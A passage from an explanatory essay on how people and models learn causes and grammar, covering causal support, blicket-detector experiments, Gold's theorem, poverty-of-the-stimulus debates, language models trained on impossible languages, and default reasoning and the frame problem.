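| Gene on, with injection | 36 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Contingency | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Causal power | 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 |
| Odds from the evidence that there is a link | 0.7 to 1 | 24 to 1 |

If the two groups of mice were alike beforehand, the first chemical switched on the gene in six of the 30 mice that would otherwise have had it off. The second switched it on in all six such mice.

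Contingency and causal power both estimate how strong a link is, assuming there is one. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's own measure, causal support, is about whether there is a link at all. It compares two graphs, one in which only background causes produce the effect and one in which the chemical can produce it too:

causal support = log [ P(data | link) / P(data | no link) ]

Each probability is an average over every possible strength of the causes. The last row of the table gives the ratio inside the brackets. The first chemical's results are slightly more likely if the chemical does nothing, because a difference of six mice could easily be due to chance.

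Causal support also depends on the amount of evidence. If the gene is on in two of four injected mice and none of four others, contingency and causal power are both 0.5, and the odds in favour of a link are about 1.9 to 1. If it is on in ten of 20 injected mice and none of 20 others, both measures are still 0.5, but the odds are about 450 to 1. The evidence for a weak link can also be overwhelming. Smoking clearly causes lung cancer, but the contingency between them is only about 0.00083, according to a figure that Griffiths and Tenenbaum quote.

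People's judgements show a pattern that the two measures of strength do not predict. Suppose there are eight injected mice and eight others, and the gene is either on in all 16 or off in all 16. The contingency is 0 in both cases, but people rate the chemical as more likely to be a cause in the first. This is reasonable, because if every mouse already has the gene on, there is no way to see whether the chemical turns it on. In the second case, the chemical could have turned the gene on in eight mice but did so in none. The odds are about 1.4 to 1 in favour of a link in the first case and 9 to 1 against in the second. Across the 15 conditions of an experiment by Marc Buehner and Cheng, causal support correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.89 for contingency and 0.88 for causal power.

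Causal support fits other data less well. When José Perales and David Shanks combined 114 sets of results in 2007, it had the lowest correlation of the models they compared, at 0.81, against 0.92 for causal power. Griffiths and Tenenbaum replied that some of those experiments had left people unsure whether the cause would produce the effect or prevent it. When they allowed for both possibilities, the correlation rose to 0.93, though a simple formula with adjustable weights did slightly better, at 0.94. Lu et al. (2008) found that people's judgements depend less on sample size, and more on causal power, than causal support predicts. Their own model also uses Bayes' rule, but assumes people expect in advance that causes are few and strong. The wording of the question also affects people's answers, which are closer to causal power when an experimenter asks about strength, in this case how likely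 the injection is to switch on the gene in a mouse where it is off.

### The blicket detector

In these experiments adults saw the effect of a cause many times. Children can manage with three or four observations. In 2000 Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on top of it. Children cannot tell a blicket by looking at it, and the experimenter secretly controls the machine. Later studies showed 4-year-olds two blocks, A and B, and asked whether each was a blicket:

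| What the children saw | Said A was a blicket | Said B was a blicket |
|---|---|---|
| A alone works, B alone does not, A and B together work twice | 91% | 16% |
| A alone works three times, B alone works twice and fails once | 97% | 78% |
| A and B together work twice, A alone does not | 0% | 100% |
| A and B together work twice, A alone works | 100% | 34% |

In each of the first two rows, the machine lit up all three times A was on it and two of the three times B was on it. A child who only counted how often each block went with the light would give the same answers in both rows. The children instead seem to have realised that A could explain the light when both blocks were on the machine.

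Suppose the children assume that a blicket always sets off the machine and nothing else does. They can then deduce both answers in the first and third rows. In the second row, B worked twice and failed once, which contradicts the assumption, so no possible world fits both the assumption and the observations. Most of the children still decided that B was a blicket. If the machine fails one time in ten and a third of blocks are blickets, Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculate an 81 per cent probability that B is a blicket, close to the children's 78 per cent.

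The fourth row is an example of backwards blocking, in which later evidence about A changes what people believe about B. Suppose one block in six is a blicket and the machine never makes a mistake. The table follows 36 typical pairs of blocks:

| Blickets | Pairs at the start | Left after A and B together work | Left after A alone works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
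| Only B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that B is a blicket | 1/6 | 6/11 | 1/6 |

When the two blocks set off the machine together, at least one must be a blicket, and the probability that B is one rises from 1/6 to 6/11. When A then sets it off alone, A is enough to explain the first result, and the probability for B returns to 1/6. Deduction alone shows that A is a blicket but leaves B undetermined. It would also leave B undetermined if five blocks in six were blickets, although the final probability for B would then be 5/6.

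In 2004, Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik tested whether children use this kind of information. They first showed the children that either two or ten of 12 blocks were blickets, then showed them the events in the fourth row with two new blocks. Nearly all the children identified A as a blicket in both cases. The 4-year-olds usually said that B was a blicket when blickets were common and that it wasn't when they were rare.

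Adults can give finer judgements. In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues told 60 students that some golf pencils contained "super lead" that a scanner could detect. Each student saw 12 pencils, of which 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 set off the scanner, depending on the student's group. The students then rated how likely two new pencils were to contain super lead before any test, after both set off the scanner together, and after one set it off alone. Their average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the probabilities from Bayes' rule. The researchers took the prior from the pencils each group had seen and adjusted nothing to fit the ratings.

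These results are a problem for the simplest theories of learning by association, in which a learner changes the strength of a link only when the object is present. B is not on the machine in the last test, but people still change their judgement of it. More elaborate association theories can explain this, but Griffiths and colleagues argue that even these theories do not explain why people learn from two or three trials with a machine but need dozens with a drug. Bayes' rule predicts this difference if people expect machines to work every time and drugs to work only sometimes.

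### How people depart from causal graphs

When two independent causes could have produced an effect, evidence for one should make the other less likely. Researchers call this explaining away, and backwards blocking is an example. After A and B have set off the machine together, the probability that B is a blicket is 1 if A is not a blicket and 1/6 if A is one. The difference between these probabilities, 0.83, measures the amount of explaining away.

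People often explain away only weakly. In a 2017 study, Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann gave 48 students stories about the economy, the weather and society in which either of two independent causes could produce an effect. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) puts the students' explaining away at only about 0.1. The right figure depends on how common and how strong the causes are, which the stories didn't specify, so this result alone does not prove an error. But the students also thought one cause more likely when they learned that the other was present, before they knew anything about the effect. This violates the causal Markov condition, because the causes were supposed to be independent. Several other studies have found the same thing.

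Perhaps the students assumed that both causes had a common cause the story did not mention. High interest rates and a small trade deficit, for instance, might both result from government policy. If so, the students were reasoning correctly about a different graph. This is plausible, and Dettki and colleagues found that the students seemed to allow for unmentioned causes. But, like a prior chosen after the fact, this explanation needs independent evidence, such as experiments that manipulate what people believe about those causes. The contrast with the pencils also suggests that people follow the rules more closely when they understand how the causes work and have just seen how common they are.

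Adults also have trouble with some causal rules. In 2014, Christopher Lucas and colleagues showed 4-year-olds and adults that a machine needed two blickets at once to turn on, then gave them ambiguous evidence about new blocks. The children tended to apply the rule they had just seen. Adults more often went back to assuming that one blicket was enough, probably because most machines they know work that way.

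In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults choose their own tests to work out which of four objects were blickets and which rule the machine followed. There were 32 possible combinations. When any one blicket was enough to activate the machine, 48 of 51 people identified both the blickets and the rule, and when all the blickets had to be present, 34 of 51 did. Other adults watched a recording of someone else's tests. With the "all" rule, 45 per cent of them identified the blickets, compared with 69 per cent of those who chose the tests. Both groups saw the same evidence, so the advantage of experimenting cannot have come only from the extra information that interventions give. People who choose a test probably have a particular hypothesis in mind when they see the result.

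### Language models and blickets

Language models have improved quickly at these tasks. In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), Google's LaMDA was largely unable to keep track of the evidence about blickets. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues tested later models on a text version of the task. The models favoured "any" rules over "all" rules, as adults do. Many still made mistakes when given a set of tests that left only one possible answer, so poor experiments did not explain all their errors. The models did better when the researchers had them list several hypotheses, treat these as equally likely and choose tests to eliminate them. This resembles replacing a strong prior with a flatter one.

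Samiei and colleagues gave six models the same task as their adult volunteers. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, was completely right in 24 of 24 trials with the "any" rule and 22 of 24 with the "all" rule, a higher proportion than the adults on either rule. The weakest model, deepseek-chat, was completely right in 11 "any" trials and 1 "all" trial. Most of the more than 20 models that Dettki and colleagues tested also followed the rules of causal graphs more closely than the students had. They showed more explaining away and usually treated independent causes as independent. They also relied more on the causes named in the story, which is correct for a puzzle but could be a mistake when there are causes nobody has mentioned.

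The blicket task gives the model a short list of objects and two possible rules, much as Mill's methods need a list of possible causes. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) used a more open-ended problem, in which AI agents had to find and repair a hidden fault in a simulated network of genes and could run any experiments they liked. The agents sometimes restored the network to health while holding the wrong explanation of the fault, even after collecting the evidence that would have identified it.

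## Why can a grammar not be deduced from what a child hears?

By the time children can work out which blocks are blickets, they have also worked out most of the grammar of their language without being taught its rules. Logic-based models described these rules very well, but that did not solve the problem of how to learn them.

### Sentences as theorems

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky treated a grammar as a formal system that produces all the sentences of a language and nothing else. Five rules are enough for a tiny piece of English. The arrow means "can be replaced with":

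1. Sentence → NounPhrase VerbPhrase
2. NounPhrase → the Noun
3. VerbPhrase → Verb NounPhrase
4. Noun → whale, or sailor
5. Verb → saw, or chased

A derivation starts from the symbol "Sentence", much as a proof starts from an axiom, and applies one rule at a time:

```
Sentence
NounPhrase VerbPhrase             rule 1
the Noun VerbPhrase               rule 2
the whale VerbPhrase              rule 4
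the whale Verb NounPhrase         rule 3
the whale chased NounPhrase       rule 5
the whale chased the Noun         rule 2
the whale chased the sailor       rule 4
```

Someone who knew no English could check every line. The rules produce eight sentences and cannot produce "whale the chased". If we let a noun phrase also be "the Noun that VerbPhrase", they produce infinitely many sentences, because a verb phrase contains a noun phrase, which can now contain another verb phrase. One of the new sentences is "the sailor saw the whale that chased the sailor that saw the whale". A few rules can therefore explain how people understand sentences they have never heard.

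The rules also group words. In "the whale that chased the sailors is tired", the verb is singular because it goes with "whale", although "sailors" is closer. Chomsky argued that counting which words follow which could not capture this kind of knowledge. His example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although it makes no sense and nobody had said it before. He was right about simple counts, but in 2000 Fernando Pereira showed that a model that also sorted words into classes gave this sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the same words in reverse.

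### From sentences back to rules

A child cannot deduce a grammar from the sentences they hear because many grammars fit the same sentences. Deduction works in the other direction, from a grammar to the sentences it allows.

English speakers turn "the whale is hungry" into "is the whale hungry?" A child could explain this with the rule "move the first *is* to the front" or the rule "move the *is* of the main clause to the front". The first rule turns "the whale that is sleeping is hungry" into "is the whale that sleeping is hungry?", while the second produces the correct question, "is the whale that is sleeping hungry?"

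Sentences that distinguish the two rules are rare. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), Yang, Bisazza and colleagues cite an estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1 per cent of those adults say to children, and report 0.22 per cent in their own data. Yet when Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got children aged three to five to ask such questions in 1987, the children made mistakes, but not the one the first rule predicts. Chomsky concluded that children must be born with a bias towards rules based on structure. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

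How poor the stimulus is depends on whether one counts the share of useful sentences or their number. If a child heard five million sentences by the age of five and only 0.1 per cent were useful, that would still be 5,000 useful sentences. Whether that is enough depends on how the child learns from them.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that some collections of languages are impossible to learn from correct sentences alone. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) sets out the proof and corrects several popular accounts of it.

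Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. The learner hears sentences from one language, one at a time, and every sentence in the language turns up at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if it reaches the right guess and never changes it, even if it does not know that it has finished. To learn a class of languages, it must succeed on every language in the class, whatever the order of the sentences.

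Gold's theorem implies that no learner can learn a class that contains every finite language and even one infinite one. Here is part of such a class:

- Language 1 contains only "it is very big".
- Language 2 also contains "it is very very big".
- Language 3 also contains "it is very very very big", and so on.
- The infinite language allows any number of "very"s.

A speaker who wants to fool the learner can repeat the one sentence of Language 1 until the learner guesses Language 1. A learner that never makes this guess has failed to learn Language 1. The speaker then adds the new sentence from Language 2 and uses only those two until the learner guesses Language 2, then moves on to Language 3, and so on.

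No strategy lets the learner learn both the infinite language and every finite one. If the learner always changes its guess to match the speaker's current finite language, it hears every sentence of the infinite language but never settles on a guess, so it fails to learn that language. If it stops changing its guess, perhaps because it has guessed the infinite language, the speaker stays with the current finite language forever, and the learner fails to learn that one.

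The theorem is about how languages relate to one another, and Johnson points out that the complexity of each language makes no difference. A learner that always guesses English will learn English, however complicated English is, and if no two languages in a class shared a sentence, one sentence would be enough to identify the right language. Giving the learner a better memory or a preference for certain guesses doesn't help either, because the proof covers every possible learner.

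The difficulty arises when one possible language contains every sentence of another. A child who wrongly thought that English also allowed "kicked Mary the boy" would never hear a correct sentence that proved her wrong. Someone could correct her, but in 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found that parents' approval depended on whether what a child said was true, and hardly at all on whether it was grammatical.

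The theorem also requires the learner to succeed even when the speaker is trying to mislead it. Children could avoid the problem by considering fewer languages, or by using how often they hear each kind of sentence as evidence.

### Innate switches

Chomsky took the first route with a theory he published in 1981. It holds that all human languages follow the same innate principles and differ only in the settings of a limited number of switches, called parameters. One switch determines whether a verb comes before its object, as in English "ate apples", or after it, as in Japanese. Another determines whether a sentence can leave out its subject, as Italian does with *piove* ("rains") where English needs "it rains". Twenty switches with two settings each would allow about a million grammars. Gold's proof needs an infinite number of languages, so it does not apply to this finite set.

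This makes learning a language nearly deductive. If the child knows that verbs come either before or after their objects, and hears "Anna ate apples" while watching Anna eat some, she can deduce that verbs come before their objects in her language. One switch can also settle several questions. Languages that put the verb before its object usually have phrases like "in Tokyo", while those that put it after usually have the equivalent of "Tokyo in". In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe this as a picture where the learner flips a few switches and "the rest follows deductively".

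But the child has to reason from what she hears, and English speakers also say "apples I like" and "looks like rain". A child who took "looks like rain" as proof that English can leave out subjects would choose the Italian setting. One casual remark would then leave her with the wrong setting permanently, unless the switch could move back, in which case conflicting sentences would keep changing it. Edward Gibson and Kenneth Wexler showed in 1994 that a learner that changed one switch at a time could get permanently stuck on the wrong grammar, even with perfect input and only three switches.

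A child who weighed the evidence would have less trouble. Suppose English speakers leave out the subject in 5 per cent of sentences and Italian speakers in 60 per cent. If only one of the first 20 sentences has no subject, the evidence favours the English setting by (0.05/0.6) × (0.95/0.4)¹⁹, or about 1.1 million to 1. In 2002 the linguist Charles Yang proposed a theory of this kind, in which children keep the innate switches but attach probabilities to their settings.

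Innate knowledge and learning from evidence are compatible. *The Building Blocks of Thought* by Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis, reviewed by Visser (2026), makes this point about concepts. According to the book, both sides of the debate over innateness agree that people learn from experience. They disagree about whether the mind starts with a rich set of resources, including tools for learning about particular subjects, or a sparse one.

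### Learning from what nobody says

The other way to get around Gold's theorem is to learn from the sentences people do not use. Suppose one language has ten sentences, and another has the same ten and ten more. A child who hears ten sentences, all of which belong to the smaller language, cannot deduce which language she is hearing, because both allow everything she has heard.

If speakers choose sentences at random, however, each sentence she heard had a probability of 1/10 in the smaller language and 1/20 in the larger. Each one doubles the odds in favour of the smaller language, and ten of them multiply those odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If she had first thought the larger language 1,000 times as likely, she would now find the two about equally likely, and ten more such sentences would make her nearly certain that the language was the smaller one. A single sentence from the other ten would rule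 out the smaller language.

Children could learn that a sentence is ungrammatical from never hearing it, which researchers call indirect negative evidence. This could explain how English speakers learn that they can say "give the museum a painting" but not "donate the museum a painting". If "donate" allowed both word orders and people used them equally often, the chance of hearing only the order in "donate a painting to the museum" in 20 sentences would be about one in a million. But a child may also never hear a grammatical sentence, such as "the bishop donated a teapot to the whale", because nobody had a reason to say it. To learn grammar from what she doesn't hear, she needs some idea of what people would have said if the grammar allowed it.

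The speaker in Gold's proof can hold back longer sentences for as long as necessary, but an ordinary speaker has no reason to. If people choose sentences at random, a child can also learn from the absence of longer ones. Suppose people using the infinite language say "very" once and, after each "very", add another half the time. One sentence in 32 would then have more than five "very"s. If a child hears 200 sentences and none has more than five, the evidence favours Language 5 over the infinite language by about 570 to 1, assuming that speakers of both use the shorter sentences in the same proportions.

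James Horning proved a general result of this kind in his 1969 Stanford thesis. He considered grammars like the five rules above, with a probability attached to each choice. If speakers produce sentences according to those probabilities, a learner who uses Bayes' rule and favours simpler grammars will almost certainly settle on a correct one in the end. The proof did not show that a child could do this in a reasonable time, because Horning's learner had to work through an enormous number of grammars.

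In 2007, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi extended the argument to any language that a computer program could generate. Their ideal learner measures a language's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and each extra binary digit in the program halves the language's prior probability. They proved that the learner's expected errors in predicting what comes next have a finite total over an endless stream of speech, so its predictions must become almost perfect. No computer could carry out this method exactly, because no procedure can always find the shortest program. But the proof shows that a lack of corrections does not by itself make a language impossible to learn.

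Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier tested the idea on real speech in 2011. They took sentences adults had said to a boy named Adam, replaced each word with its part of speech, and compared several kinds of grammar. A list of every sentence fitted the data perfectly but was very long, so it had a low prior. Grammars that only specified what could follow what were shorter but allowed many sentences nobody had said. With enough data, a grammar with nested phrases, like the five rules above, had the highest posterior. It could handle questions like "is the whale that is sleeping hungry?", although none occurred in the data.

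So a learner must be able to consider grammars with nested phrases, but does not have to assume from the start that language has them. The result from Perfors and colleagues therefore weakens the case for an innate rule about questions. It does not explain how a child would come up with the right grammar, because they supplied most of the candidate grammars themselves.

### Infants and syllables

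Before children can learn grammar, they have to pick out the words in speech. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested whether eight-month-old infants could do this from syllable statistics alone.

They made up four words, such as "golabu" and "tupiro". A speech synthesiser repeated them for two minutes in a flat voice, without pauses and in random order, except that no word came twice in a row. Inside a word, each syllable was always followed by the same next syllable. For example, "la" always followed "go". After a word ended, any of the other three could follow, so each possible next syllable had a probability of one third.

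A loudspeaker then repeated one item at a time for as long as the infant kept looking towards a blinking light beside it. In the first experiment, the infants listened for an average of 8.0 seconds to the words and 8.9 seconds to the same syllables in a new order. The second experiment was harder because it compared words with "part-words", which had also occurred in the recording, where the end of one word met the start of another. The infants listened for about 6.8 seconds to the words and 7.6 seconds to the part-words. Infants often attend longer to less familiar sounds, so the difference suggests that they had learned which syllables belonged together.

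The words had also occurred three times as often as the part-words, so the infants might only have noticed which sequences were more common. In 1998 the same researchers repeated the experiment with words and part-words that occurred equally often, and infants still distinguished them.

These are strong results for two or three minutes of listening, but a child who knows that "golabu" is a unit still has much to learn before forming a question. *One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022) uses the same Bayesian program to find words and to learn grammar. The program searches for short programs that could have generated its input. It found the words in a similar stream of syllables and learned artificial languages with nested structures.

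### The past tense

Some researchers doubted that children need rules. Their main example was the English past tense. Many children say "went" correctly, later sometimes say "goed", and eventually stop making the mistake. The usual explanation was that they had learned the rule "add *-ed*" and applied it too widely.

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a neural network that did something similar without containing a rule. It received a coded version of the sound of a verb and produced the sound of its past tense. After each mistake, a training procedure adjusted the strengths of the connections between input and output. They first trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, then added 410 more, about 80 per cent of them regular. The network began to add *-ed* to irregular verbs it had got right, then gradually produced the correct forms again.

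Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the errors appeared because Rumelhart and McClelland had suddenly changed the proportion of regular verbs given to the network, which does not happen in what parents say. The network also produced forms no child would, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Because it received only sounds, it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense. It could as easily have learned to form the past tense by reversing the verb's sounds, which no human language does.

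Most of these objections were about this particular network. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a more modern network learned nearly all its training verbs without a sudden change in the mixture. The next year Maria Corkery and colleagues found that its answers for made-up verbs varied between training runs and did not match people's especially well. In Pinker's own theory, which combined both approaches, a rule produces regular past tenses, and remembering an irregular one blocks the rule. The theory fits the 1992 finding by Gary Marcus and colleagues that children typically make errors like "goed" only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

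The debate was about what a child learns from verbs such as "walked" and "jumped", and both sides accepted that she learns it by induction.

### Language models and innate grammar

Modern language models are much larger neural networks trained to predict the next word. Nobody gives them a grammar, yet they write fluently. Some researchers, including Steven Piantadosi in 2023, have argued that this refutes Chomsky's case for innate grammar.

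Futrell and Mahowald make a more moderate argument. They point to experiments in which researchers found representations of phrase structure inside language models and changed the models' output by altering them. They also describe a study by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues in which networks trained only to turn statements into questions learned to move the first verb, while networks trained on the same sentences to predict each next word tended to learn the correct rule, which is based on structure. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that a learner needs biases, but that these can be soft preferences, like a Bayesian prior, rather than strict limits on which grammars are possible. They accept that people may be born with such preferences, and that some may be specific to language.

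In a 2023 reply to claims about language models, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility" (quoted in Bowers and Mitchell, 2025, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*). If so, the models do not explain why human languages are alike in so many ways.

### Impossible languages

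Researchers can test this claim by altering real text to follow rules found in no human language, then training a model on it. Kallini and Potts (2025) point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that raising a child on an impossible language would be deeply unethical, and that adults taught one in an experiment already know another language.

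The usual measure is perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, learned ordinary English more efficiently than any of their altered versions of it. Bowers and Mitchell object that the hardest versions were simply more random or more complicated. One version shuffled every sentence at random, which left no word order to learn. Another used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so the model had to learn many word orders. Several other versions were almost as easy as English.

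Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, which is no better than chance. Real languages also differed more in difficulty from each other than from their own altered versions. The study prepared the text and trained the model somewhat differently from Kallini's group, which might explain part of the disagreement. But an advantage for real languages that depends on such details would be a poor explanation of why human languages are alike.

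Larger models seem to find many of the changes easier still. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, measured how much each change increased perplexity:

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| A fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Verb endings moved four words later | 33% | 13% | 1% |
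| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |

The larger models had learned ordinary language before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered text, so these figures do not show how easily the models would have learned an impossible language first. The earlier training may have helped, just as knowing English would help an adult learn to read it backwards.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that a model can be informative about language even if it can learn impossible ones. They cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Linguists also have no agreed list of impossible languages, and Leivada, Montero and colleagues note in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) that the field still lacks a solid theory of what is impossible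 in human grammar. It is unclear, for example, whether reversed English counts as impossible, because it keeps the words of each phrase together.

On balance, the evidence suggests that these models have a weaker bias than people do, or a different one. This makes them poor explanations of why languages are alike, but it does not show that a child needs an innate grammar. That depends more on whether a learner without one can learn a language from the amount a child hears.

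### How much language a child hears

Yang and colleagues collect estimates of how many words children hear by age five, which range from 6 million to 60 million. Large language models typically train on trillions of words. A model trained on five trillion words receives 100,000 times as many as a child who hears 50 million.

On the podcast Brain Inspired, Griffiths said that probability theory explains this difference well. A learner whose prior favours the right kind of answer needs less evidence to reach it. In the example of the two small languages, each sentence doubled the odds in favour of the smaller one. A learner who started with even odds reached 1,024 to 1 after ten sentences, but one who started at a million to one against the smaller language would need about 30 to reach the same odds.

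Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best language model on 10 million or 100 million words. The main test checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model reviewed chose correctly in 81 per cent of pairs after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score about 90 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

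The models do worse on the constructions that Chomsky's argument depends on. Yang and colleagues tested four of these, including questions with two verbs, like the one about the sleeping whale. After training on 10 million words, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent overall but barely above chance on questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Built-in biases, two of them specific to language, improved the models' grammar in general but not consistently on these constructions.

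The comparison with children is rough because each side has advantages the other lacks. Many of the models read their text up to ten times, and the text already has spaces between the words. Children hear language from people who respond to them and point at things. Bazin and colleagues also found that models learned about as much from Wikipedia as from speech to children, which suggests that models don't learn the way children do.

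Yang and colleagues conclude that innate syntax is not the only way to generalise beyond the input, since their models did better than chance after training on as little as 10 million words. Bazin and colleagues emphasise that no model has reached human performance on that much data, so the results do not refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. They add that the models' failures do not prove that innate grammar is necessary. These conclusions are compatible, because a learner can pick up part of a pattern without an innate grammar and still do much worse than a five-year-old.

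### Giving a network a prior

If neural networks need so much data because they have the wrong prior, a better prior should let them learn from less. McCoy and Griffiths tried to transfer a prior from a Bayesian model to a neural network in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; journal version 2025).

They started with a prior over simple artificial languages, in which languages with shorter descriptions were more probable. One of these languages consists of the strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They drew thousands of languages from this prior. For each one, they trained a copy of the network on some of the language's strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting connections so that a new copy would learn that language better. This method is called meta-learning.

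They then tested the network on 56 artificial languages that it had not seen. It learned them from about as few examples as Yang and Piantadosi's Bayesian program did, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many. It took at most two and a half minutes per language, and the Bayesian program took up to seven days.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* that distillation gave McCoy and Griffiths's network a good starting point but not a prior. A Bayesian learner keeps weighing its prior against the evidence, whereas nothing in the network's later training preserves its initial biases. When they trained the network for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had, it fitted its examples more closely and did worse on new strings.

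They also tested the network on strings with a number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 As, it correctly predicted where a string should end only up to 38 As. The Bayesian program had found the rule, which works for any number. This is good evidence that the network learned differently from the Bayesian program, but it is less clear that the network differs from people in this respect. English has a similar pattern in "the whale the sailor saw dived", where two nouns are followed by two verbs. Most people can't follow the sentence with three of each, "the whale the sailor the captain hired saw dived".

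McCoy and Griffiths also trained their network on 8.5 million words that parents had said to children, more than the Bayesian program could handle. Its perplexity (lower is better) was 19.67, compared with 19.75 for an ordinary network. The benefit was larger with less data, at 51.2 compared with 57.4 when they trained small networks on one thirty-second of the words. Bayes' rule predicts this, because a prior matters most when there is little evidence. The network also did better on sentences with several nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", which resemble the repeating patterns in the artificial languages. On most other aspects of English grammar, the artificial languages gave it little or no consistent advantage.

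## Could logic be repaired to handle uncertainty?

Many researchers in artificial intelligence would have preferred to avoid probabilities. A program can use a sentence such as "all penguins are birds" for many purposes without anyone having to assign it a probability. In the 1970s, they began looking for ways to keep such sentences while letting a program make sensible assumptions that it could later drop.

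### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird will assume she can fly. They will give up that conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin, although nothing they knew before was false. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* gives another example, in which someone sees wet streets and infers that it has been raining.

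In classical logic, the kind the Logic Theorist used, adding a premise never withdraws a conclusion, because a new premise can only rule out possible worlds. From the premises that all birds can fly and that Tweety is a bird, it follows that Tweety can fly. If we add that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins cannot fly, that conclusion still follows, but so does its opposite. The premises now contradict each other, so no possible world satisfies them all, and every statement follows from them.

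A programmer could list the exceptions to the rule that birds can fly, but the list would have to cover ostriches, chicks, birds with broken wings and much else. Another option is the rule "every bird that is not abnormal can fly". To apply it to a bird named Tweety, the program must first prove that she is not abnormal, and it can't prove this from the fact that she is a bird. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007) explain this difficulty in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, using the example of professors who normally teach.

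### The frame problem

Programs need such assumptions most when they reason about actions. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem, the problem of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one for painting an object and one for moving it. Suppose someone paints a red chair blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. A program with only these rules can deduce that the chair is in the garden but not that it is blue, because the rules don't exclude the possibility that moving a chair changes its colour.

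A programmer can add a "frame axiom" stating that moving an object does not change its colour, and another stating that painting it does not change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000 frame axioms. Some would also be false, since moving a chair into a pot of paint does change its colour. Researchers wanted a single rule that facts stay the same unless there is evidence that they have changed.

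### Defaults and abnormalities

In 1980 Raymond Reiter proposed adding a new kind of rule, called a default, to ordinary logic. One default is "if x is a bird, and it is consistent to assume that x can fly, then conclude that x can fly". Given that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins cannot fly, assuming that Tweety can fly is inconsistent, so the rule does not apply. Reiter's default for the frame problem was, roughly, "if a fact holds before an action, and it is consistent to assume that it still holds afterwards, then conclude that it does".

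A default's assumption has to be consistent with everything the program ends up believing, which partly depends on the defaults it applies. Reiter therefore defined an *extension* as a set of beliefs that contains the known facts, everything that follows from them, and the conclusion of every default that applies, but no unsupported beliefs. A set of facts and defaults can have one extension, several or none.

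McCarthy's method, circumscription, keeps the rule that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. More exactly, it considers only the possible worlds in which the set of abnormal things cannot be reduced to a smaller subset without breaking a premise. A conclusion follows if it is true in all these "minimal" worlds.

Defaults can conflict. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) discusses the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, there is one extension in which he is a pacifist and one in which he isn't. Hanks and McDermott accept only conclusions that hold in every extension, so they draw no conclusion about him, which seems reasonable in his case.

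### The Yale shooting problem

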